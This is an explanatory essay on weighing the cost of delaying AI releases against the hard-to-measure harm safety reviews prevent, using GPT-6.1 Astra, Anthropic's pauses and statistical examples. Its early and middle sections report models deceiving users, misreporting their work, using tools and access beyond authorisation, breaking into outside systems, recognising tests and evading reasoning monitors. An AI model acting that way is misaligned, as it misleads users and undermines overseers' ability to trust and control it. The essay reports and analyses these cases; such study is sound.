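# Counting the cost of delay and the harm prevented in AI safety review

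## What does a safety review decide, and what can be seen afterwards?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an AI model it had planned to launch in October. The model had failed the company's own safety tests. Decisions like this are made in a safety review, the process of testing an AI system and deciding whether it may be released or used, and under what conditions. When a review stops a launch, people wait for the system or never get it, but they may also be spared harm it would have done. Outsiders could put dates on the loss from the Astra decision almost at once, but they can still only guess how much harm, if any, it prevented.

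### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

GPT-6.1 Astra was due to follow GPT-6 Astra, which had come out on 3 September, and to run ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. OpenAI built it to work as an agent, carrying out demanding tasks with less human help. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in testing the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less lazy than GPT-6 Astra but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within the scope of what the user had authorised and telling the user what work it had done. It did worse than GPT-6 Astra on both, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), though Jain did not say how much worse in the remarks quoted. She also told the Wall Street Journal, which broke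 the story, that the model had used outside tools and services, and gone beyond its assignment, without asking permission (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

Where a safety review sets the bar is a matter of judgement. Jain, quoted by Kobie (2026) in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, says a developer has to find a line between keeping a model within scope and keeping it from giving up when a task "hits friction". An agent is not much use if it stops at every obstacle, but if it works around all of them, it will sooner or later bypass one that somebody put there on purpose.

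Accounts differ on whether OpenAI delayed the model or cancelled it. The Associated Press headline, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), calls it a delay. Gangwar wrote "canceled" but noted that a later launch was still possible. OpenAI had confirmed that it "would not release" the model, in the wording of Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, and later events fit that account better. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the programmer Simon Willison compared it with its predecessors in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026). The previous Astra in his comparison is GPT-6, although he includes a GPT-6.1 version of Sol, the cheaper model in the family. But OpenAI had also said it would build later versions on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra, as Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping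 Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. OpenAI therefore probably cancelled one version and delayed the product line.

The delay from the planned October launch to 17 November is between 17 and 47 days, depending on which day in October OpenAI had in mind. Other losses were visible within a day. Jackson saw users promising to switch to models from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and pointed out that OpenAI had lost a flagship launch on the eve of its developer conference. Putting a monetary value on any of this takes further assumptions, but the dated evidence is available.

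Much less information was available about the harm avoided. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected comments from scientists outside the company on 29 September. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was clearly right and compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli also said that the public information at that point did not show how likely harm from GPT-6.1 Astra had been. That likelihood is hard to estimate partly because the harm would have depended on how people used the model. Agents working in groups can behave in ways that tests of a single agent do not predict, and their behaviour can change with the size of the group. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford thought the flaws could pose serious risks, especially if such a system gained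 access to real people's data and accounts. But Barez had to infer what "scope and authorisation" meant because OpenAI had not publicly explained the terms. Barez also warned that no set of tests can reveal everything a model might do in a new situation.

Someone can think the decision was right without knowing what it prevented, just as they can approve of a car recall without knowing which driver would have crashed.

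*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes part by part through the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the document in which OpenAI set out the model's test results. On most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its makers and users intend, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and so took the similar scores as a sign that alignment had worsened.

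Honest reporting was one of the two things GPT-6.1 Astra had failed on, but this does not show that the decision in September achieved little. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been far worse than the model that replaced it, or only a little worse but enough to fail. Finding out would require comparing the two models' test results, and even these are only indirect evidence of harm in the world.

### Who reviews frontier models, and what they can order

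Most of the people who can stop a release are inside the company that wants to make it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards during research, when staff begin to use a model, and when the public does. The company can order whatever measures it likes at each stage. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some training for Astra. It paused certain larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for longer, and restarted the largest on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

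Outside evaluators test models and report what they find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists alignment tests by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, alongside the company's own. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the process in more detail. SecureBio, which assesses the risk that people will misuse AI in biology, got access to the model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It had found that an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening when the separate screening software around the model was switched off. SecureBio did not order any changes, but OpenAI chose to act on the finding and supplied a changed variant, which refused every request. SecureBio submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch.

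This is about as clear a before-and-after comparison as the field offers, but it still does not yield a figure for harm prevented. Every variant with its full production safeguards had refused the task from the start, so the repair strengthened a second safeguard behind one that was already working. It is unknown whether anyone would eventually have got past the first.

Government institutes also test models. The one most involved in the Astra case, the UK's AI Security Institute, contributed evaluations to the GPT-6 Astra system card. On the day OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, the institute published further findings on GPT-6 Astra, which had been on the market for 25 days. Jackson reports that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models and invented fake identities to deceive software developers. It often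 seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. The findings informed the public, but nobody was obliged to act on them. Jackson objects that no regulatory framework lets governments decide whether a model is safe enough to release, which leaves the decision to firms with strong financial reasons to release it. Barez welcomed OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but also asked for independent oversight of how companies make such decisions.

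### Four possible outcomes

A *hold* is a review's decision to delay, restrict or cancel a release. The term covers GPT-6.1 Astra, on either account of what happened to it, and Anthropic's decision, which Kobie mentions, to offer its model Claude Mythos only to approved organisations. A *wrong hold* is a hold on a system that would have done no serious harm. A *wrong release* is the release of a system that then does serious harm. "Wrong" describes how things turn out, or would have turned out, rather than how well the reviewers did their work. A team can make a wrong hold on excellent evidence, and a careless team can reach the right decision by luck.

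Wrong holds are hard to identify mostly because their definition depends on a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened had the decision been different. Identifying a wrong release takes little guesswork, since the system went out and the damage followed. For a hold, the counterfactual is a launch that never took place. *Prevented harm* is the harm that would have occurred without the hold and did not occur with it, so any claim about prevented harm depends on what that launch would have caused.

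Suppose developers propose releasing 100 AI systems, 10 of which would do serious harm. The reviewers do not know which 10. They hold 8 of the harmful systems and 9 that would have been harmless, and the other 83 go ahead.

| Decision | The system, once released | Outcome | What an observer sees | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | would have done serious harm | Prevented harm | A hold | 8 |
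| Hold | would have done no serious harm | Wrong hold | A hold | 9 |
| Release | does serious harm | Wrong release | A release, then harm | 2 |
| Release | does no serious harm | Sound release | A release and no harm | 81 |

Someone who could see the whole table would find a fairly good review. It stops 8 out of 10 dangerous systems and needlessly holds 9 others. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad the harms are and how much is lost to each delay, but someone with the whole table would at least have the right numbers to argue about it.

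The observer sees only 17 holds and 83 releases, 2 of which did harm. The first two rows look identical from outside, so the observer can't separate the 8 from the 9, and the number of harmful systems among the 17 could be anything from none to all. If all 17 were harmful, the review caught 17 of 19 dangerous systems and did very well. If none were, it missed the only two dangerous systems and held up 17 harmless ones for no benefit.

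A review team with no skill, working on a safer set of systems, would leave much the same public record as the competent team in the table. If only 2 or 3 of 100 systems were dangerous and the team chose its 17 holds at random, then on average about 2 harmful systems would still get through, and fewer than one of the holds would have prevented any harm.

We can calculate the delay, by contrast, without knowing which systems were dangerous. If each hold lasts 30 days, the 17 holds add up to 510 days. A product manager can truthfully say that safety review delayed the developers by a total of 510 days and that nobody can name a disaster it averted. The head of the safety team can answer, just as truthfully, that only 2 of the 83 releases went wrong, but neither statement accounts for the 8.

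Real reviewers know more than this observer because each hold comes with test results. A model that repeatedly exceeded its authorisation in testing is more likely to belong in the first row than one that narrowly missed a score. Such evidence can greatly improve the guess, but it is still a guess about a launch that did not happen. The example also makes the observer's task too easy by assuming that harm always comes to light. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Australia's Medicare system, and according to Jackson the company seemingly took weeks to tell Australian officials. That was a test model, but harm from a released model could go unnoticed in the same way, and the observer would then count that release among the 81.

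A cost or benefit is *legible* when a decision-maker can easily see, count and compare it. The claim at issue is that delay is legible and prevented harm is not. If it is true, a company weighing the two will tend to give delay too much weight, even when everyone involved is honest and trying to decide well. The claim could be wrong about either one, since the delay figures may be less reliable than they look and prevented harm may leave more traces than the table shows. Critics of drug regulation claim the reverse, that everybody hears about the victims of a bad drug but nobody sees the patients who die waiting for a slow approval.

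## How is the cost of a delay worked out, and how reliable is the figure?

A *delay cost* is what the public and the developer lose because an AI system arrives later than it would have. The developer's share should be the easy part to calculate, since a company knows its own forecasts, salaries and computing bills. It consists mainly of lost sales, a smaller lead over rivals, the running cost of extra checks, and staff and machines that the company can't use as planned. OpenAI and Anthropic both said in 2026 that safety measures had cost them a great deal, but they gave a figure for only one of those costs, and it was a percentage.

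### Lost sales

Suppose a company expects a new model to add $10 million a day to its sales, and its reviewers hold the model for 42 days. The simple figure for the loss is 42 × $10 million, or $420 million. But many customers who want the model will still want it six weeks later. If 60% of the sales merely come later, the company gets $252 million of the money after all and loses $168 million. As a formula:

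delay cost = days of delay × expected sales per day × share of sales lost for good

The $168 million is the difference between what the company earned and what it would have earned had the model launched on time, so it will never appear in the company's accounts. Like prevented harm, it is a counterfactual. All three numbers in the formula involve guesswork.

The 42 days start on the date the model would otherwise have launched. Launches are also delayed for ordinary reasons. If engineers needed another 14 days to fix bugs anyway, the hold cost the company only 28 days of sales. With GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders knew the planned month but not the day.

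The $10 million is a forecast. It should include only additional sales, not those the new model would take from the company's older ones. Sales are also limited by the company's computing power, however many customers want to buy. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because use of GPT-6 Astra was straining its capacity.

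The 60% figure depends largely on what competitors do. Customers are less likely to wait if a competitor releases a strong model during the hold, and more likely to wait if competitors are holding models back too. In the table, only one guess changes at a time.

| Assumption | Days of delay | Sales per day | Share lost for good | Delay cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 42 | $10 million | 40% | $168 million |
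| The launch would have slipped 14 days anyway | 28 | $10 million | 40% | $112 million |
| Demand is weaker than forecast | 42 | $6 million | 40% | $101 million |
| A rival launches during the hold | 42 | $10 million | 70% | $294 million |
| Rivals hold models back too | 42 | $10 million | 20% | $84 million |

Combining all the low guesses gives $34 million, about a fifth of the original figure. Even the high estimate may be too low, because customers who switch to a rival can stay away long after day 42.

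A company can get better at estimating the cost of a delay. After a dozen launches, it knows roughly how fast customers take up a new model and how many cancel while they wait for one, and it can compare each new forecast with the sales that follow. When a launch is delayed, the company can't observe what sales would have been had it launched on time, but it can estimate them from earlier launches whose forecasts it could check.

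### Idle staff and computing power

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let workloads resume one at a time. It also paused training for two weeks, and the largest planned run was still on hold when the company described the measures on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) does not estimate the loss in dollars. The company wrote only that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

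The two-week pause cost OpenAI the value of the work that didn't get done, minus the value of whatever its people and machines did instead. Salaries and machine costs don't count, because OpenAI would have paid them anyway. The company still got quite a lot done during the pause. Staff attacked and strengthened its own research systems, and machines ran smaller training jobs and evaluations. OpenAI would have had to do some of that work sooner or later.

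A company short of computing power loses more from each idle machine. The pause might have cost OpenAI less than the machines' rental price suggests if it could have switched them from research to serving customers. Otherwise, it might have cost more, because the research OpenAI gave up was worth more than the rent.

It is also easy to count the same money twice. The $168 million in the example is sales, and the company would have spent part of it on running the model. If running costs took half, the company is only $84 million worse off. Adding the full bill for idle servers to the full $168 million would count both the lost income and the expenses it was going to cover.

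OpenAI's next pause began after an incident on 20 September, when an AI agent in a test environment got around the limits on its network access and reached a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper, says that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models and running them with tools. ChatGPT and the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models ran as normal, so the pause took no product off sale. But OpenAI decided not to resume the training run in which the incident happened, and to start a new one with more measures to keep the model aligned. The cost of the pause therefore includes the discarded work, which a count of the days lost would miss.

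Even the number of days is uncertain. OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, which is 11 days. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision to halt came hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September. A pause that started then would have lasted 6 days. Perhaps some work stopped on the 20th and the rest on the 25th. No one could have worked out the cost in advance, because OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

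The cost of transferring staff is even harder to estimate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. If 100 engineers each cost $1 million a year (an invented figure), six weeks of their time would cost about $11.5 million. But they are still working, so not all of that money is lost. The earlier group also moved indefinitely, so six weeks is the wrong period for them.

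### Anthropic's three delays and the lead over rivals

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for slowing AI development and described the measures the company had taken itself. Three of these were delays, and they held up different things.

Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned settings a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

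Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm. It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. In a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei calls these two measures "costly delays" but does not give the length of either.

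Johnson combines the three, describing a six-week delay to a model's public release and limits on its use by employees. Nolan's headline also refers to a pause in release, although Nolan explains in the article that the company had pushed back training. A reader who relied on the headlines might multiply 42 days by a model's expected daily sales and calculate a large loss for a model that Anthropic had not yet begun to train. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the current products stay on sale during the pretraining delay. The delay will reduce sales only if the finished model reaches customers later than it would have, and Anthropic may make up some of the time before release.

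The sales formula fits the paused releases much better, but it can't be applied without dates. Limiting internal use has a different cost, because Anthropic's researchers use its models to build the next ones. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR believed that help from AI was much of the reason. Researchers who can't fully use the best model presumably work more slowly, but METR's estimate doesn't show by how much.

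Amodei stressed that the pretraining delay would reduce a company's lead. He argued that six weeks is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the nearest rival is three months behind and keeps working, a six-week delay uses up about half the lead. Faster progress makes this worse. If the pace has doubled in a year, a six-week delay forgoes as much progress as a company would have made in twelve weeks the year before.

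But a lead shrinks only if the rival keeps working. In August, OpenAI paused work just days after Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios drew its headline, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, from that contrast. OpenAI was presumably losing ground at that point, but by the end of November both companies had held work back. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), which posted the passage on the forum LessWrong, Roger Dearnaley suggested that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. If so, the gap between the two companies may have hardly changed, and Anthropic lost ground mainly to everyone else.

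Dearnaley's estimate is hard to check. OpenAI's delays of two weeks and 11 days total 25 days, compared with 42 or more for Anthropic, but OpenAI stopped mostly reinforcement learning and evaluation while Anthropic postponed pretraining, so a day of delay isn't worth the same in both cases. Converting a lost lead into dollars would also require knowing how many customers choose a model because it is slightly ahead, and how long they stay.

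### The running cost of extra checks

The one published figure is OpenAI's August estimate that its new monitoring system used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the *inference compute* (the computing power used to run a model) that it monitored. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, it produces and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which use more computing power. OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for Sol and more capable models, and for every use of Astra with tools.

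The 20% is measured against the compute used for monitored inference, but it is easy to misread as a share of a whole cluster. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the burden as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster devoted to policing other models. If a cluster does 100 units of work and 30 of them are monitored inference, monitoring adds 6 units. Even if all 100 were monitored, it would add 20, which is a sixth of the new total of 120. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its computing power the system covers, so outsiders can't convert the 20% into dollars. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers, which makes it a private cost, at least for now.

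The percentage also doesn't count people's time. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Some of those stoppages will interrupt harmless work.

Other checks need far less computing power. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude assesses the safety of each conversation immediately after responding. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the check adds only a short instruction and a few tokens of output. On Claude Fable 5, it caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1% of the rest. That would still mean around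 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations, and sorting through them may use up some of the machine time saved.

Zhang and colleagues were looking for misuse by customers, while OpenAI was watching for break-ins and other unauthorised behaviour by its own models, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI overpaid. It still shows that the running cost depends heavily on how engineers build the check. A figure from August 2026 may be a poor guide to the price of the same protection a year later.

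### What the stock market made of it

Investors have money at stake when a company delays a product, so a fall in its share price might serve as an estimate of the cost. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei published the essay, when the company had been on the stock market for only 11 days. The rise added $190 billion to the company's value, bringing it to $1.42 trillion, according to a report from South Korea, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026).

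Taken literally, this would mean that the delay had a negative cost of $190 billion. 정 reports a market view that the safety measures had increased trust in the company, but also mentions bargain hunting after the shares dipped below their offer price the week before. Technology shares were rising generally, with Alphabet up 7.4%. There was also other news about Anthropic, including a Reuters report that it had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Nobody can say how much of the rise came from the delay.

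Even on a quieter day, ordinary movements in the share price would have hidden a loss of $168 million. Anthropic was worth about $1.23 trillion before the rise, so a loss that size is around 0.01% of its value.

### Delay cost as evidence of seriousness

Companies have a reason to mention these costs in public. A developer that didn't care about safety could still say it did, but it would avoid giving up money for it. Economists call such a sacrifice a costly signal. Amodei used the idea when he wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a newsletter writer in August that getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum. He added that OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon.

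A costly signal is convincing only if outsiders can tell that the company really gave something up. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to use its machines for later stages of training anyway, in which case it would lose little by pausing. Other commenters thought Anthropic was unlikely to fake the sacrifice, because a whistleblower would probably expose it and Anthropic would lose trust for a small gain. These arguments about incentives are reasonable, but Anthropic could settle the question more directly by showing an independent auditor its training schedule from before the decision.

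The company must also not get the money back in some other way. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in August that even more researchers would have left OpenAI without a pause. Replacing them would have been expensive, so the pause probably saved the company some money too. Amodei's strategy relies on such rewards. He wrote that many recruits had joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that rivals then became more interested in it, and that customers sometimes had a similar effect. This may be a good way to spread better practices, but it weakens the claim of sacrifice, because a delay costs less on balance when it attracts more recruits and customers.

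Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes makes a near-term sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. At other times, he thinks, circumstances leave it no choice in ways that are not obvious. A sacrifice that a company is forced to make provides little evidence of its priorities.

If the cost is real and the company accepted it freely, it shows how much the company was willing to pay for the delay. If the company in the example believed that an accident would cost it $2 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, a $168 million hold would make sense if it lowered the chance of that accident by at least 8.4 percentage points. An outsider who knew both sums could infer roughly how worried the company was. But the company might be wrong about the danger, and it might be paying partly to please regulators or keep its staff.

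The harm a delay prevents is separate from its cost. If two models with the same expected sales are each held for 42 days, each delay costs $168 million, even if one model would have caused a disaster and the other no harm. Holding a popular, harmless model would cost more than holding an obscure, dangerous one. Inefficiency also raises the cost. If a review spends 84 days on tests that need 42, the cost doubles to $336 million without making anyone safer.

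Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said of the August pause that pacing AI development should mean laboratories take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than wait for a fixed period. Anthropic has said that it will extend its pretraining delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would raise the cost of the delay, but outsiders would need to see the results of the security and alignment work to know whether the extra weeks had been useful.

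## Why do prevented harms leave no record?

A company can use its earlier launches to estimate the sales it lost to a hold, but a safety team has much less evidence for estimating the harm it prevented.

### Only one outcome happens

Statisticians describe the problem in terms of *potential outcomes*. Let u be an AI system and Y the serious harm that follows a decision about it, in dollars. Y_release(u) is the harm if the developer releases the system, and Y_hold(u) is the harm if reviewers hold it. The harm that the hold prevents is the difference between them:

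prevented harm = Y_release(u) − Y_hold(u)

If releasing a system would do $500 million of harm and holding it would do none, then holding it prevents $500 million of harm that nobody can observe. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect of the decision on it. A pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course can't spend the same year on the old one. Holland points out that even flicking a light switch on and off to compare the results assumes that nothing else about the room has changed. Nobody can release an AI model to the public and then return to the same starting conditions to see what would have happened if it had been held.

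This problem affects every decision, but a wrong release is easier to identify than a hold that worked because its missing value is much easier to fill in. When a released model does $500 million of damage, the missing value is the harm it would have done if nobody had used it, which is roughly zero. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same simplification in lending, where analysts treat the outcome of a refused loan as known because an applicant can't default on a loan the bank never made. When reviewers hold a model, the missing value is the harm a launch would have caused, which could be anything from nothing to a catastrophe.

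### The decision removes the data needed to judge it

As a graduate student, D'Amour advised a company that wanted to know whether machine learning could improve on its loan officers' decisions. When an officer had approved a loan that the software would have refused, the company could check the repayment records to see which decision was right. It could not do this when an officer had refused a loan that the software would have approved, because the loan was never made.

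*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. A label is a recorded outcome, and the decision-maker's choices determine which cases get one. In the paper's example, a court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge grants bail. Judges try to release the safer defendants, so those released are not a random sample. If 15% of them miss their court date, the rate among those jailed would probably have been higher had they been released. How much higher depends on how well the judges chose, which the researchers want to find out.

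Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues partly avoided this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail decisions in New York City. They trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. They could test it because chance largely determines which judge hears a case, and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants, and one releases 900 while the other releases 800. The researchers can let the algorithm pick 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to jail, then compare the remaining 800 with the strict judge's 800. They know how everyone in both groups behaved, because a judge released them all.

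The algorithm did better than the judges. In one simulation, it cut missed court dates by about a quarter without jailing more people. In another, it jailed about 42% fewer people without increasing missed dates. These figures are less certain than the comparison between judges because they cover the whole caseload. The researchers had to use released defendants with similar records to estimate what jailed defendants would have done, and a judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the records. Courthouse News reports that the economist Ashesh Rambachan later analyzed 758,027 New York decisions and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

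No such comparison is available for AI reviews. A developer usually makes one decision about each model, and no other developer releases an identical model under a more lenient review. Outsiders can learn from the harm released models cause that a stricter review would have caught more, but they can't learn from any release that a looser review would have done just as well. Without further assumptions, they can say only that somewhere between none and all of the holds prevented harm, as in the example of 100 proposed releases.

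### Serious harms are rare

Testers do see a model before it launches, but a short series of tests can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose a model passes 300 independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing all 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

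(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives 300 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so 300p ≈ 3 and p ≈ 1%. The same steps for n tests give an upper limit of 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule because some were claiming to have no deaths or complications. They recommend it for series of more than 30 patients.

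At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 1% means 10,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 300 clean tests can't rule out nearly 10,000 failures a day with 95% confidence. Ruling out more than one failure a day would take about 3 million clean tests. The tests would also need to be independent and representative of what users do. Three hundred rewordings of one question provide much less information than 300 different questions.

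Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a single attempt can miss. They gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests. When they took one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five by this measure, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

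An automated judge marked these answers, and with so many samples, even rare mistakes could matter. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of the requests would produce at least one false alarm. But it flagged answers to only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B, so mistakes probably don't explain most of Llama's 74%, unless the judge was much less accurate on Llama's answers.

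Developers can't close the gap just by testing more. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day. The paper's method extrapolates from small tests to larger numbers of queries. When it used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. These forecasts are useful, but 90,000 queries is still far fewer than the billions that models handle each day.

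The rarer the harm, the harder it is to tell a good review from a useless one. Suppose 1 release in 100 would cause a disaster, and a review halves that risk. Over 50 releases, the chance of having no disaster is about 61% without the review and 78% with it. A clean record is the most likely result either way, so it is only weak evidence that the review helped.

### The public uses a different version

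When reviewers find a fault, the developer usually repairs it before launch. After SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra was too willing to help people evade biological screening, OpenAI supplied a modified version. Public use of GPT-6.2 Astra therefore can't show what the early variant would have done.

Suppose a model would have exposed someone's private data in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, and a repair reduces this to 1 in a million. Over 10 million sessions, the repaired model exposes private data 10 times instead of 1,000. The review has prevented 990 exposures, but people can count only the 10 that happened, and a critic can point to those as evidence that the review failed.

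Comparing the two versions can also overstate the review's contribution, because engineers might have found the fault without the reviewers. A repair can introduce new faults, so the comparison has to cover more than the behaviour the developer set out to fix.

### A rival may release something similar

The examples so far assume that a held model does no harm. But if people who would have misused it turn to a rival's model instead, the hold may move harm to the rival's product, and Y_hold(u) has to include that harm.

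Suppose criminals would use a new model to commit 20 serious frauds a month, and its developer delays its release for three months. If no rival releases a similar model, the delay prevents 60 frauds. But if a rival releases one after the first month, and criminals use it to commit 14 of those 20 frauds each month, 28 frauds still happen and the delay prevents only 32. The first developer's incident log would include none of those 28, and the company might sincerely claim to have prevented all 60. If the rival's safeguards were so weak that criminals committed 35 extra frauds a month with its model because of the delay, those would total 70 over the two months, and the delay would have caused more frauds than it prevented.

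A delay can also postpone harm instead of moving it elsewhere. If the developer releases the same model unchanged after three months, the frauds start then. The delay still helps if banks use those three months to improve their defences.

Competition also undermines the standard statistical assumption that the outcome in one case doesn't depend on decisions about others. The method D'Amour describes for judging decisions with selective labels relies on this assumption. It is reasonable for small loans to people who don't know each other, but much less so for AI models competing for the same users. A hold could also prevent more harm than the developer's figures suggest, if rivals hear about the fault and repair it in their own models.

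### Successful precautions can look unnecessary

To save memory, early programmers often stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent years finding and fixing this fault, known as Y2K or the millennium bug. Estimates of the worldwide cost range from around US$300 billion (an article in The Conversation) to as much as US$500 billion (Quiggin 2005, *The Y2K scare*). On 1 January 2000, very little went wrong. In the United States, some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice and a spy satellite worked poorly for a while.

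The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), that the spending on Y2K repairs had been necessary. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts under United Nations auspices, also credited the repairs, but conceded that the full extent of the threat "will never be known". The Australian economist John Quiggin concluded that most of the money had been wasted.

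Quiggin's most persuasive evidence comes from places that seemed to have done little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999. That November, a British group called Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries around the new year. Those countries had no serious trouble, and neither did small businesses and schools that had not prepared. If Italy was otherwise similar to Britain, its experience showed roughly what would have happened in Britain without the repairs.

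But Italy may have done more than it seemed. Goodwin (2000), in *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, explains that the £1.6 million Italy had supposedly spent covered only the running costs of its coordination office, not the billions spent by government departments and businesses. Russia really had spent far less than Britain, but Goodwin says its work was far from over, because organisations had often just set their clocks back or switched to manual methods and would eventually have to replace the equipment.

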